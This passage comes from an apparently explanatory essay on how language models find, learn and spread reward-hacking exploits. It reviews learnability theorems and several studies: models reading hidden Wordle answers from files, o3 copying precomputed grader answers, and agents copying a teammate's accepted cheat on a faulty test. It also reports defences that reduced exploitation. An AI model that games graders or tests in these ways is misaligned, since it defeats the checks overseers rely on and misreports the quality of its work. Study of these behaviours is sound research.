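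*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a single gradient update is enough to learn parity if the model receives the correct earlier results while it learns each new one. In a second theorem, the model generates the earlier results itself, but training still compares each one with its true value, and a filter blocks later steps until the earlier ones become informative. Both versions learned the task in experiments with 32 secret positions among 64 bits. With neither the filter nor the correct earlier results, the model got better at the intermediate steps, but its final answers stayed at chance.

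A model that can write intermediate steps may still fail to learn a task efficiently if training doesn't show it what to write. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a model must decide whether three points in a graph lie on the same cycle. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent can't learn this task efficiently when nothing in training specifies the intermediate symbols, even if the model is allowed to write them. In the paper's experiments, transformers could learn such tasks when the training data demonstrated suitable steps.

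These results only weakly support this route to exploits, because nobody normally demonstrates the right intermediate steps of an exploit that developers don't know about. Two later results depend less on such demonstrations.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) assume only that some of the training text contains worked solutions. In one experiment, models learned to predict sequences that gave the parity of 50 input bits, and a quarter of the sequences included the intermediate results. After training on millions of sequences, a model that always chose its most likely next symbol still guessed the answer without working it out. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final answer then quickly raised accuracy to 100%, and the model began to write out all the steps.

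Their theorem makes a stronger assumption, that the reward checks the whole written solution. In each round, the model generates answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them until it reproduces their mix. Worked answers are always correct, while direct guesses are correct half the time. If $p_t$ is the share of worked answers in round $t$, then

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = 2\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

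The odds of a worked answer double each round. Once more than a third of answers are worked, working out the answer becomes the model's default. Reaching that share takes six rounds from a starting share of 1%, and only 19 from one in a million. But each round needs enough answers to include some worked ones, which means many millions when only one in a million is worked.

The factor of two comes from the success rate of guessing. If the alternative succeeded only 5% of the time, the odds would grow twentyfold per round. An exploit that a model finds by reasoning would spread the same way, fastest on tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

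The model still has to learn something from the initial examples for reinforcement learning to work. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers and only a tenth of the examples showed the intermediate steps, the models never learned from those examples, and reinforcement learning could not succeed.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a model trained without worked solutions. The model is given two separate chains of points and a starting point, and must name the last point in the starting point's chain. It can write other points along the way, but the reward depends only on the final answer. At the start of training, the model is slightly more likely to move forward along a chain than backward.

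The farther the model starts from the end of the chain, the less signal the reward contains. In a simplified version, suppose the model moves to the next point with probability 0.6 and otherwise jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to end on either chain. If it starts two steps from the end, it is right 68% of the time. If it starts 20 steps away, it is right 50.002% of the time, so moving forward slightly more often barely changes the reward.

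Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a one-layer linear transformer learns to follow chains of any length if enough training examples start near the end of the chain. Training time grows at most with the square of the chain's length. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length. The easy examples play the same role as the simpler functions that earned rewards for digital organisms.

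They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles of varying difficulty, again rewarding only final answers in the required format. The table shows the model's accuracy on puzzles of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of the training puzzles | Accuracy on difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| Only 15 | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row matters most for exploits because the model learned a way of reasoning that also solved puzzles harder than any it had trained on.

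### Searching for shortcuts in games

Evidence that capable models find exploits at run time became common in 2025. The research organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3 used exploits in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, and Palisade Research reported that reasoning models gamed a chess environment. Later studies measured this behavior more systematically.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text-based games and access to a simulated file system. They planted shortcuts there, such as a file containing the answer, so that software could record whenever a model used one. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any change in behavior came from what the model had read and done so far.

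In one experiment, each model played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and could remember the earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first looked up the hidden answer. After that, they almost always looked up the answer in later games too. Some of this consistency could arise because certain runs were more prone to hacking from the start, but that wouldn't explain why the first hack often came only after several games.

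Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this experiment, which ran each model 20 times. In the main benchmark, they exploited planted bugs in games in 50% and 40% of runs respectively, so they weren't generally unwilling to hack. Another test used Wordle with the answer hidden at six levels of difficulty. Both models read the answer in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in none when they had to look for it. Having to search seems to have been the obstacle for these two models in Wordle. The other three models also hacked less often when the answer was harder to find.

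Most models hacked more as the games became harder, for example when they had fewer guesses. Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes open a file out of curiosity, which their software would count as a hack. But in some cases, models described the shortcut as a cheat in their written reasoning before using it.

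### What the two DeepSeek models can show

The Wordle experiment covers the discovery of an exploit but not its reinforcement. To learn whether training makes such discoveries more common, researchers would ideally compare versions of one model that differ only in their training on rewards. Thaman approximated this comparison in a benchmark of 13 models on tasks such as analyzing logs and speeding up programs. The models could use tools, and the prompts didn't mention exploits.

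In one case, o3 listed the files in its task folder, found answers that the grader had computed in advance, and copied them. This took two tool calls, compared with about eight for an honest solution. Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. These models found the exploits by reasoning during the task, although some may have learned similar tricks in training.

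DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task and is much too large to be due to chance.

The later training therefore probably caused the difference, but the comparison can't show how. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero better at finding exploits or more willing to use them. V3's examples may instead have suppressed exploits that the shared starting model would have used, and the study doesn't report how often that model used exploits. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all training after the initial stage differed. The study also doesn't record whether R1-Zero had discovered exploits during training and earned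 rewards for them.

Other companies' models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of cases, while OpenAI's reasoning models did so in 6.8% to 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, used none on the standard tasks. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a model that often exploits graders.

Every model used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, where successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from zero to 1.8% and Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2%, although neither increase is statistically significant by itself. The harder versions offered the same exploits, so the models probably used them more because honest work was harder.

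### Learning an exploit from a teammate

A model can learn of an exploit from another model's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in groups of AI agents, again without changing any weights. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

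In most experiments, the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's cheat could have influenced the agents by showing them a method or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Several of the experiments help separate these explanations:

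| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A working cheat from an unnamed source | 20% |
| No cheat, but a statement that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

The third row shows that many agents could work out a cheat once they knew how acceptance worked. They had lacked apparent permission to cheat, not the ability to find the exploit. Seeing a method also seems to have mattered, since many agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. The rows come from different experiments, so they don't measure exactly how much each influence contributed.

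Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A model can therefore see an exploit it is able to use and still not use it.

The influence mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Making the behavior last would probably require changing the weights. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would make it last, but in the arithmetic-puzzle experiments, a small share of hacks among the training examples was enough for some models.

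Groups can also search more widely than single models. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit, there is about a 23% chance that at least one agent in a group of 256 finds it, and the others can then copy it. In Vaid's networks of that size, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents might also combine partial discoveries, somewhat as sexual reproduction combines parts that evolved separately. The cheats in these experiments were too simple to test this.

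### Does reasoning have a limit of its own?

Someone could still defend a weaker version of the original argument. Gradient descent may not need a gradual path to an exploit, but the model must be able to find it by reasoning, and some exploits may be too hard to find that way.

Reasoning at run time can't find every exploit. Reflection alone never uncovered reward tampering, and models were less likely to find the answer in Roth and colleagues' games when it was hidden more deeply. If an exploit required a random 20-character password that nothing in the environment revealed, reasoning would be no better than guessing.

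But the weaker argument depends on what information is available, whereas the original one depended on what earns a reward. An exploit that earns a reward only when complete may still be easy to find if the model can read the grader's code, because the code can reveal every part at once. Developers can make exploits harder to find by removing such clues. Thaman tested a combination of restricted file access, stricter checks and other protections, which reduced the average rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in how often models completed the tasks. Some of these protections also blocked exploits outright, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of hiding information alone.

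The limit can also move during training. Suppose an exploit takes 12 steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.7. The model completes the exploit in 1.4% of its attempts. If training on honest tasks raises the probability per step to 0.9, it completes the exploit in 28% of them. This can happen without training ever rewarding any part of the exploit, because training rewards the same skills on honest tasks. Once the exploit succeeds often enough, training can reinforce it directly.

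Ran-Milo and colleagues' puzzle results support the first half of this argument, since practice on easier problems extended what the model could solve. Their negative theorem shows that learning to reason can still require a gradual path, because a model that sees only very hard problems may never learn to reason well enough to solve them. Developers train language models on tasks of varying difficulty, which gives general reasoning skills the gradual path that a particular exploit may lack.

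Better reasoning doesn't always lead to more exploitation. It also makes honest solutions more successful, which reduces the advantage of an exploit, and training can make a model less willing to use the exploits it finds. The rate of hacking is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a model can find exploits, or of whether it has become better at finding them.

To separate the two directly, researchers could train a model only on honest tasks with secure graders, then ask both the original and the trained version to find newly invented flaws in other graders. If the trained version found more, training would have improved the model's ability to find exploits without ever rewarding one.
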